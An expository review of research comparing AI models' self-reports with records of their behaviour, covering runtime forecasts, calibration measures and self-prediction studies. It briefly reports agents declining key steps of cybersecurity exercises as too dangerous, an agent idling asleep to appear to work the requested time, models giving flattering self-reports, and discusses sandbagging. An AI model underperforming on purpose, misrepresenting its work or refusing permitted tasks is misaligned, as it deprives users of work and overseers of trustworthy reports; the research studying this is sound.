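# Records of AI behaviour as evidence of capabilities that self-reports understate

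## Capabilities, self-reports and records

People can find out what an AI system can do by asking it or by examining whatever records survive of its past work. The two often disagree, and sometimes the records show an ability that the system's own description leaves out.

Runtime is a simple case. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol how long it would need for each of 222 tasks, and timed it on the same tasks in separate sessions. The median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median run took 6 minutes.

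In this case, the model's self-report understated its speed. Self-reports also overstate abilities, so a modest one proves nothing until someone has compared it with the model's behaviour. Even that comparison can go wrong because the word "can" is ambiguous. It may refer to the model alone or to a product built on it, and to one lucky success or to a reliable skill.

### Models, systems and scaffolds

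An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI system" only for one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. The same glossary describes an AI agent as able to make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. A language model's scaffold is the surrounding software that lets it act as an agent by supplying tools, prompts and feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in nearly the same sense, to mean the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

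The scaffold can change the result a great deal. In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a fixed length of time and checked when they stopped. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 61% of 98 runs inside Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but in 27% of runs on the same tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. Some of the drop probably comes from the outside provider that carried the Claude Code runs, since Astra also did worse when the researchers sent Codex runs through the same provider. A finding that Astra keeps to time therefore applies to the model in a particular setting.

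### Capability, propensity and performance

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it usually does. A propensity is what the system tends to do at its ordinary settings. Performance is what it did on one occasion.

Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people who compare machines with humans had neglected this distinction. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone takes this to mean that babies do expect things to fall, and that only their poor motor control hides it. He calls such an obstacle a performance constraint. Removing the constraint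 can also confirm that an ability is missing. Because chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, researchers taught one of them, Nim, sign language, but he never acquired the grammar.

Firestone's machine examples are mostly image classifiers, and one of them shows how hard it can be to tell an unused ability from a missing one. Many classifiers rely on texture, so they label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. When researchers trained such networks on pictures whose texture no longer indicated the right label, the networks used shape instead. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape all along but that nothing in their environment had required it. The new training could equally have created the ability.

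Propensities need separate treatment because a system can fail a task that is well within its capability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, write the difference down as a pair of curves. For a capability they use a standard formula from the theory of exam questions:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it always rises with ability. More of a propensity, however, does not always make success more likely. The model for propensities therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one and rescales the product, so that success is likely inside a band and unlikely on either side of it.

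Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A risk-seeking system chooses the 1% chance of $500 and a risk-averse one chooses the certain $10, so both get the question wrong no matter how well they can calculate expected values.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a set of cybersecurity exercises with unexpectedly low scores. They read some of the low-scoring attempts and found several in which the agent had declined a key step, often calling it too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. Those zeros are evidence about the agent's willingness to do the exercises and only weak evidence about its skill. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point that comparing a task's demands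 with a system's capabilities is not enough to predict what the system will do.

### When a success counts as a capability

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin think it is too permissive to say that a model has a capability whenever there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds, though they think most practitioners assume something close to this. The standard allows for the possibility that a model fails at something it can do, but a model told to reply "57" to everything would also meet it for 23 + 34, without doing any addition. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a test may pass it without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

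Under their revised account, a model can do X if there are conditions in which its output reliably succeeds at X, across tasks of that type, whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of the output. "Trying" is their shorthand for output best explained in this way, and the account doesn't depend on whether a model really tries. One way to check for trying is to vary the question. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this check and scores the rest.

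This handles refusals well, because they don't count as attempts. It also plausibly describes safety training as making a model much less likely to try to write hate speech, but about as likely as before to succeed when it does try.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several problems with their account. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no harmless variation to test with. Behaviour alone may never establish what a model is trying to do. If a model attempts only a handful of tasks, those attempts are weak evidence. And if training left a model that no prompt could get to try a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would want to say that it had lost the ability.

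The account also depends on somebody finding the right conditions. Elicitation means trying to find them through prompting, tools, a larger budget or further training. A poor result after little elicitation may be due as much to the evaluator's lack of effort as to the model's limits. Results from further training are harder to interpret, for the same reason as with the image classifiers. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model, but they allow that if very little retraining produces the skill, the original model probably already had it.

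### Two readings of "can"

"The system can do X" can mean, in a weak sense, that the system has done X at least once or would do so given enough attempts. In a strong sense, it means that the system does X reliably when given the task. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in two attempts out of a hundred and, when asked, replies that it cannot solve such problems. Its reply understates its ability in the weak sense but is correct in the strong sense.

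The weak reading needs a minimum chance of success, or it would credit a system with any task it could complete by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random. Given enough tries, it would produce any text, including a proof, but nobody would say it had the ability to write one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets both a lower and an upper cutoff by sorting tasks according to a model's chance of success. Tasks with a chance close to zero are out of reach, and tasks above a chosen threshold count as reliably solvable. The tasks in between are those the model sometimes gets right, including by lucky guesses. The threshold can be anywhere above zero, so anyone who calls a task "reliably" solvable has to choose a threshold and should state it.

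The appropriate reading depends on what is at stake. A company that wants a system to run its payroll needs the strong reading. Someone worried about a cyberattack may care about a single success, because the attacker can keep trying and ignore the failures.

A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks, because one failure may come from an unstable output, an ambiguous question or a mistake in reading the answer.

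What an AI system "can" do also depends on the conditions. A chatbot without web access that tells a user it cannot look up today's news is right about itself as a product, but the same underlying model may do it easily in a scaffold with a browser. People have to decide whether the reply was about the product or the model before they count it as an understatement.

### Kinds of self-report

A self-report is a system's own statement about its abilities or behaviour, made before, during or after a task. The four common kinds differ in how easy they are to check.

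| Self-report | Made-up example | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| General description | "I am not good at long proofs" | Results on many tasks of that type |
| Forecast for a named task | "I have a 40% chance of fixing this bug" | One run, or better, repeated runs, of that task |
| Confidence in a finished answer | "I am 90% sure this is right" | A grade for the answer |
| Account of a finished run | "I ran the tests and they passed" | The step-by-step log of the run |

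General descriptions are the hardest to score because they usually don't specify the task, the conditions or the sense of "can". They are also what most users get when they ask a chatbot what it can do.

A self-report is a form of behaviour, so propensities shape it. One propensity that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured ranges from holding back to ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on things one does not know about. A system near the cautious end would probably deny abilities it has, and one near the other end would probably claim abilities it lacks, so neither system's self-report would be a good guide to its capabilities.

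### Kinds of record

A record is any stored trace of what a system did, from a single saved answer to a full log. According to Dubois and colleagues, a log can hold the instructions and messages the system received; its replies, reasoning and tool calls; the results those tools returned; and details such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the step-by-step log of one run.

Evaluation transcripts come from designed tests. The evaluator knows the task, the scaffold and the limits on the run, often has repeated attempts at the same task, and usually has a score for each. Usage logs come from ordinary work and conversation. They cover tasks that people wanted done, but users chose them for their own reasons, and often nobody graded the outcome. To interpret such logs, Dubois and colleagues advise finding out what instructions and safety filters the system had and whether the users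 knew they were being recorded. Anyone may be able to inspect published outputs, such as a proof or a working program, but these may include no record of how many attempts failed first or how much a person contributed.

What a run can show depends on how much of its record is kept. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which GPT-6 Astra had finished a practical task on time, as instructed. In 14 of them, the agent had apparently completed the work and then put itself to sleep until the time was up, but a timer alone would have recorded all 49 as successes at working for the requested period.

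*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also offers some evidence on which parts of a transcript to keep. For tests that models have largely mastered, it compares the models' reasoning, tool use and messages as sources of information about capability. In some domains, the reasoning and tool use were informative, but the messages, which are how self-reports normally reach people, were not.

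### What a language model has to go on

A language model describing itself can draw on its training text, its instructions, and anything else in its context, such as the conversation so far or a file it has opened. People wrote much of the training text before the model existed, so the information it contains about AI abilities is mostly about earlier systems. The instructions may list the available tools, or leave one out.

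The accuracy of a model's self-report can depend heavily on what is in its context. Language models have no internal clock, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a run they had just finished had taken. With the session in its context, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps, other clues to time and the model's encrypted reasoning, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.38. Most of that rise came from exam-style questions, but on the remaining tasks the factor was still 1.7.

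Many agents had been searching their own transcripts for clock readings. An agent's account of a finished run can therefore be accurate without much self-knowledge, because the agent is reading the same log that a researcher would read. An agent has no such log when it forecasts a run.

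## How self-reports are tested against behaviour

To test a self-report, a researcher asks a model to predict its own behaviour, measures that behaviour separately and compares the two. In most studies, the researcher asks for a percentage, such as the model's chance of solving a certain problem or how often it would act in a certain way in a hundred similar situations.

Testers need to keep the prediction and the behaviour from influencing each other. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, so a model asked to forecast whether it can solve a short problem could solve it while making the forecast. For this reason, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched off hidden reasoning when they asked for forecasts on short coding problems. Conversely, if the prediction stays in the conversation while the model works, the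 model may act to match it.

A single run is weak evidence about the accuracy of a self-report, because a model that gives itself a 70% chance of success and then fails may still have made a good forecast. Researchers therefore need many tasks, or many attempts at each.

### Bias, ranking and calibration

Signed bias measures whether predictions are too high or too low on average:

signed bias = (1/C) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

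Here C is the number of tasks, ŷᵢ is the predicted success rate on task i, and yᵢ is the measured rate. A negative result means the model understated its success. Some measures drop the sign. The "calibration gap" in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), for example, is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it is the same whether a model's confidence is 20 points below its accuracy or 20 points above.

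A model can get the average wrong and still know which tasks are harder for it. The Pearson correlation, r, picks this up:

r = Σ (ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)(yᵢ − mean y) / √[Σ (ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)² × Σ (yᵢ − mean y)²]

It is +1 when predicted and measured rates rise and fall together in a straight line, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

When each attempt simply passes or fails, researchers usually report discrimination as the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pair every success with every failure, and count how often the success had the higher forecast:

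AUROC = (pairs where the success had the higher forecast + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model is well calibrated if its stated chances match actual frequencies, so that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gave a 70% chance. To calculate the expected calibration error, a researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the gap between average forecast and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard method to split the Brier score into a calibration error and a "resolution", which is higher when forecasts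 separate successes from failures.

In this made-up example, a model ranks five tasks perfectly but understates its success on all of them.

| Task | Forecast | Successes in 10 attempts | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | −40 points |
| B | 45% | 9 | −45 points |
| C | 30% | 7 | −40 points |
| D | 15% | 4 | −25 points |
| E | 5% | 2 | −15 points |

The average forecast is 31% and the average success rate is 64%, so the signed bias is −33 points. The correlation is 0.98. The AUROC is 0.86 rather than 1 because a few attempts at the easier tasks failed and a few at the harder ones succeeded. The Brier score is 0.26. A constant forecast of 64% would have a better Brier score, 0.23, despite an AUROC of only 0.5.

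Adding 33 points to each of the model's forecasts would remove the bias and lower the Brier score to 0.15, without changing the correlation or the AUROC. Anyone with a record of the model's results can therefore correct a steady understatement, but this kind of adjustment would not help if the model ranked the tasks badly.

A good AUROC may also show only that a model can tell easy tasks from hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates this from the harder problem of telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In the first few steps, one small agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 between tasks but 0.61 within a task. Over whole runs, the within-task AUROC was 0.65, while a predictor that only counted the steps taken reached 0.75.

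### Forecasts before and during coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues used these measures in three experiments. In the simplest, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read each of 1,140 Python problems and estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt. The researchers warned the models strongly against predicting success and then failing. Even so, every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models overestimated less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, so they could partly tell which problems they would solve.

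In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, each for one coding problem. Before deciding whether to accept each offer, it estimated its chance of success. If it accepted, it earned $1 within the scenario for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. Everything that had happened so far stayed in the conversation.

To build the offers, Barkan and colleagues took 271 problems that every model in their original group had solved and 193 that none had. (They adjusted the problems slightly for two models that came out later.) They used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable problems in a sequence of nine once. A model that accepted every offer would therefore break even, while one that accepted only the solvable ones would make an average of $0.50 per offer.

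Experience helped some models. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, the right proportion, and its profits rose. Yet its AUROC did not improve and its forecasts fell only a little, so it made more money mainly by declining more offers. GPT-4.1 barely changed and its profit stayed near zero. Every model remained overconfident, even after seeing its own failures.

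The design also let the team check whether the stated forecasts had anything to do with the models' choices. An agent that wants to maximise the expected value of some function u of its wealth w should accept an offer when its chance of success is above a threshold p, where

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The threshold p is one half if each dollar is worth the same to the agent, and higher if the agent is averse to risk. Nearly all of the models' decisions fitted a threshold of this kind, and all the models acted as if they were averse to risk. The models were therefore acting on their forecasts, and they made poor decisions mostly because the forecasts were too high. The instructions had told them to decline any job they weren't confident about, which may explain some of the caution. A cautious model may turn down work that it thinks it would probably finish, so a refusal alone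 doesn't show that it underrates itself.

The choice of problems limits what the AUROC can show in this experiment. All the models in the original group had solved the same 271 problems and failed the same 193, so a general sense of what language models find hard would be enough to tell the solved problems from the failed ones.

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from software projects. They had up to 70 tool calls for each of 499 tasks, and after every call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they got to know a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. Every model was overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, because they gained confidence even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly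 than on those they solved. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence could expose a model that is sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict which questions it would otherwise get right. An overconfident model would give too many wrong answers on purpose and score below its target.

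The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, but later work with other models has found similar results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini agents, after finishing their work, predicted a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best calibration, though they were still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks after reading only the task description. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2's forecasts were 13 percentage points too high, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 points too high. The small models' Brier scores were between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than if they had forecast 50% every time. On a harder benchmark, all the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell by more.

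### Whether a prediction is about the model itself

A model can correctly predict its own behaviour without self-knowledge. Similarly, someone who guesses that a stranger would do worse in an organic chemistry exam than in a spelling test is probably right, but knows nothing about that stranger in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a set of tests in *Strangers to Themselves* to separate this kind of general knowledge from knowledge of a particular model.

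Blandfort and Pawar ran nine evaluations on nine models. They tested three of the models both with and without reasoning, which made twelve configurations in total. Most of the evaluations measured propensities, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, lying under pressure or breaking company policy. One, called Capability, measured accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from the MMLU test. In each evaluation, a model had to predict a rate for every exam subject or type of situation. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims and chose all the settings before scoring the final test data. Of the 13 outcomes they specified in advance, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

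Before interpreting a low correlation, the researchers calculated how high it could have been. The Capability evaluation had 20 questions per subject. With so few questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will often score 70% or 90% by luck, so even a perfect predictor of true accuracy would not match the scores exactly. The researchers simulated repeated measurements of each model and calculated the scores' reliability, which is how well the repeats agreed. The square root of the reliability is the noise ceiling, the correlation expected from a perfect predictor. If the reliability is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9, and a correlation of 0.45 is half the ceiling. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5.

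The generic-subject control repeated each question with the same information but replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general". Models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI in general. If models had special knowledge of themselves, their answers about themselves should have been better predictors.

| Information given | Who predicts, and about whom | All evaluations (r) | Capability (r) |
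|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's past results | The model, about itself | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| The model's past results | Another model, about this one | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 | +0.43 |
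| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | Simple average, with no questions asked | +0.53 | +0.83 |

(The rows for past results cover eight of the nine evaluations.)

Noise cannot explain the low figures. The median self-report from a description was 0% of its ceiling, and the median prediction from the exact questions was 27%. The predictions were also stable when Blandfort and Pawar asked for them again.

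The simplest way to predict which subjects a model will find hard is to look at which ones other models find hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is particular to one model as 1 − (r_pool / c)², where r_pool is the model's correlation with the average of the others and c is the noise ceiling. This share was about 4% in the Capability column, against about 97% on an evaluation of breaking company policy. Models had almost the same pattern of strengths on Capability, so a model's failure to beat the general question there is weak evidence about its self-knowledge. To forecast its score, a model also has to assess whether its answers are right, which depends on knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law as much as on self-knowledge.

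A model asked about AI in general may imagine what it would do itself, in which case the control would also draw on self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions so that the word "you" didn't appear before the final question, and again found no advantage for asking about the self. However, a separate check did find something like this on Capability. When a model read exam questions and predicted another named model's score, its answers fitted its own results (+0.28) better than the other model's (+0.21). Reading a question may give a model some sense of whether it could answer, and this may influence its prediction whichever model it is asked about. The evidence is weak, because a related advantage in the development data did not reappear in the final test.

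Blandfort and Pawar also found a small sign of self-specific knowledge elsewhere. After they accounted for the average of the other models, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour. This came mostly from the evaluations of demographic bias and of giving in to users. They note that the correlation could reflect ordinary skill at reading the questions, which this group of models happened not to share.

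#### Why another model reads the history better

When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own past results, it predicted its behaviour in new conditions less well than Claude Sonnet 4 did from the same results. In a follow-up, six of the models each read their own history and those of the other five, and made predictions from each. They did about as well with their own history (+0.24) as with the others' (+0.25), which shows that they were not especially bad at judging themselves and that the useful information was all in the record, available to any reader.

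Sonnet 4 seems to have done better partly because its initial guesses were better. Even without any history, it gave varied answers about how often a named model would misbehave, on questions where the models themselves denied that they ever would. The history improved Sonnet 4's predictions less than it improved the models' own.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model would have no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. A language model produces its output one step at a time, but a rate such as "gives in to users 30% of the time" is a pattern across many separate conversations, so no single step contains that number. Training also does not reward the model for keeping track of its own habits, though its training text contains plenty about how AI assistants behave.

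Making the models larger or training them on their own records did not clearly solve this. The frontier models' self-reports were 0.02 better than the smaller models', with an uncertainty range from −0.12 to +0.17. Training a model on its own measured behaviour taught it to predict similar behaviour, but also changed how it behaved. This change was largest in Llama-3.3-70B, whose self-reports after training partly described its earlier behaviour.

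#### Why naming the self raises predicted ability and lowers predicted harm

Models gave different estimates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant bad behaviour, models that saw only a description put their own rate 15 points lower than that of AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On Capability, where a high rate is good, models put their own rate higher. On an evaluation where neither a high nor a low rate was flattering, the difference disappeared. This pattern is consistent with a bias towards favourable answers, whereas a habit of giving low numbers about oneself would not explain the Capability result. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

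The wording of the question contributes to the denials. A model asked whether it would do something bad tends to state a policy, "I would not", and answer zero, but the same model estimates a frequency when asked how often a typical assistant would do it. Describing the bad behaviour more clearly made the denials stronger. One model's average prediction fell from 75% to zero after the description spelled out that the behaviour was picking a wrong answer to gain points.

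The signed biases for Capability are the study's most direct evidence on whether models understate their ability. When the models read a description of the exam, they predicted scores 8 points too low for themselves, and their predictions for AI agents in general were 15 points below the models' actual scores. When they saw the exact questions, their predictions were 7 points too high for themselves and 5 points too high for AI in general. Whether the models understated or overstated their ability therefore depended on what they had read. The low predictions were not modesty about themselves, because the models also gave low predictions for AI in general.

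### The dispute over questionnaires

Some researchers have used personality tests from psychology instead of asking models how often they do something. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models also did tasks that research on people has linked to those traits, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported, but had little effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

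Broad traits may be the wrong thing to ask about, because even in people they rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, compared Big Five items with narrow ones about a particular behaviour. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, and a narrow one whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, answers to the narrow questions had an average correlation of +0.40 with behaviour on three tasks, while answers to the Big Five items had almost none. A fourth task, on implicit bias, had a correlation of −0.59, which lowers the average to +0.25 when included. The team had expected a negative correlation on that task, because people who try hard to suppress a bias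 sometimes show more of it.

Much of this success depended on running the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues ran them in separate sessions, nine of the eleven models no longer showed a positive link between self-reports and behaviour. The correlation for giving in to users fell from +0.47 to −0.07. The models' self-reports stayed fairly stable between the two set-ups but their behaviour did not, so the questionnaire had probably been influencing what they did next. The correlation for honesty, which the team measured through the models' confidence in their answers, fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. Narrow questions are better than broad ones, but a researcher who wants to predict behaviour in later conversations has to test them in separate sessions.

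The wording of a question also affects how accurately models report their ability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had twelve models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate each attempt on several measures, including their confidence, effort and ability. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Across the groups of models and levels of difficulty, using the best rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effort ratings were also less overoptimistic, so a model's overconfidence depends partly on which question it is asked.

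Some models' low scores on a questionnaire about self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to cope and succeed, look like clear evidence of understatement. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a ten-item scale with a maximum score of 40, on which adults average about 30. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18 every time and GPT-4o scored 21 or 22, yet all ten models correctly answered every maths and common-sense question in the study. Grok 4 had the highest overall score but missed important details when it summarised texts.

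The evidence is weaker than it looks. The models answered only three maths questions and three common-sense ones, and all of them got every question right, so the results could not show which models had rated themselves too low. The scale also covers much besides ability. The models gave their lowest ratings to a statement about finding ways to get what they want when someone opposes them, and those ratings may reflect how a polite assistant should sound more than what it can do. Scores could also vary widely. One Qwen model rated itself 10 before doing any task and 30 after the maths questions. When Jackson and colleagues asked the models whether they were sure, those that changed their scores mostly lowered them.

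### The same gap in people

Self-reports and behaviour also disagree in people, including when people rate their own abilities. A meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found an average correlation of only 0.10 between questionnaires on self-control and laboratory tasks meant to measure related mental skills. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) combined earlier studies and found almost no relation between how well people say they can read others' feelings and how well they do it in tests. In a study reported in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who claimed to be good at monitoring their own thinking tended to be worse at telling which of their answers to pattern puzzles were right.

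Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, blame part of the problem on the tasks. Many give unreliable results, so that the same person scores differently on another day. A standard formula in the theory of testing shows how this weakens a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of task)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the questionnaire and 0.4 for the task. The observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.3, even though nobody has misjudged themselves.

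Dang and colleagues mention several reasons why tasks are unreliable, such as too few trials, the person's mood, noise in the laboratory and distance from the screen. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* adds that psychologists designed many of the tasks to produce the same effect in nearly everyone. That is useful for studying how the mind works in general, but it leaves only small differences between people, which random variation easily hides.

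Reliability cannot account for the whole gap. With the reliabilities in the example, an observed correlation of 0.10 would still mean a true one of only about 0.17. Dang and colleagues also argue that the two methods call on different mental processes. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* discusses one difference, which is that questionnaires ask about typical behaviour while tasks measure people at their best. This is close to the difference between a propensity and a capability. In the same study, of pupils at low-income French schools, questionnaires predicted outcomes related to social and emotional skills better than a behavioural task did, and the teachers' answers predicted them best. A short test is therefore not always better evidence than an opinion formed by watching someone for months.

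The human figures don't apply directly to AI. Psychologists usually compare people with one another, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compared the same model under different conditions, and Kocielnik and colleagues compared the same model under different settings. Tests are also much easier to repeat on a model than on a person. Poor reliability may explain part of the gap between people's self-reports and their behaviour, but Blandfort and Pawar measured the noise in their own tests and still found the self-reports weak.

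### Which way the errors run

These tests do not show that AI systems generally understate their ability. In both Barkan and colleagues' study and *Blind Spots*, every model's forecasts for specific coding and command-line tasks were too high. The exam predictions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the low self-efficacy scores are hard to interpret.

A model that overstates its ability on average can still understate it on particular tasks. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of success on each of 100 problems, but always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. Its forecasts are 20 points too high on average, but 30 points too low on every problem it can solve. Someone who looked only at its successes would conclude that it understates its ability. To show that a model does understate its ability at some kind of task, a researcher has to choose the tasks before seeing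 the results and count the failures too.

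## Where self-reports understate ability, and why

The clearest understatements are about speed. A clock can measure how long a run took whether or not the work succeeded, so the evidence can't come from successes alone. Understatements about skill are harder to establish, and there is less evidence for them.

### Forecasts of running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared forecasts by three agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, with separate runs. The 222 tasks ranged from exam questions to rebuilding a program from scratch. The agents had no time limit and could not see or change the timer.

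| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median run | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Average overestimate | about 3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

The average overestimate is the geometric mean of forecast divided by runtime, so errors in opposite directions cancel out, which they don't in the typical miss. If an agent forecasts 10 minutes for each of two tasks, and one takes 5 minutes and the other 20, its average overestimate is 1 (meaning none) but its typical miss is 2.

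All three agents had the same median forecast, so Sol looks the most modest mainly because it finishes soonest. To see whether the forecasts followed the length of the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted this line:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime) + error

Forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes if β is 1, and are much the same for every task if β is 0. The fitted value was 0.89 for Sol and Fable, and 1.12 for Astra. Sol therefore had a fair sense of which tasks were longer, and someone with a log of its past runs could improve its forecasts by dividing them by three.

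Slightly older models did much worse on this measure. In a preliminary study of program rebuilding, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to write a forecast as the first line of each run. Their forecasts averaged 99 and 72 minutes, with β at 0.24 and 0.19, so both forecast about an hour and a half regardless of the program. Opus 4.8's forecasts looked good because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so a similar habit made it look four times slower than it was.

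*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) reports a larger overestimate on shorter tasks. Its 68 tasks included summaries, haiku and debugging, and mostly took seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Language models do not generally underrate their speed, however, because two small open models underestimated how long they would take. OLMo3-7B's median estimate was 0.55 of the true time, and Qwen3-8B's was 0.78.

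Garikaparthi also asked GPT-5 which of two tasks would take longer, choosing 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was generally quicker. GPT-5 got only 2 right. It seems to have judged time by how hard the tasks looked, but the sample is small, and in three pairs the two times were within half a second of each other.

Agents can overestimate how long a task will take, but coding agents systematically underestimate how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) they will use, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). An agent that made both errors would be greatly underestimating its tokens per minute. That would be consistent with having no information about its own speed, but the two studies did not test both forecasts in the same agents.

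### What the clock leaves open

Runtime depends on the whole system, much of which is invisible to the model. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a company's online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. A forecast of 10 seconds would understate the model's speed in the first two cases and overstate it in the third.

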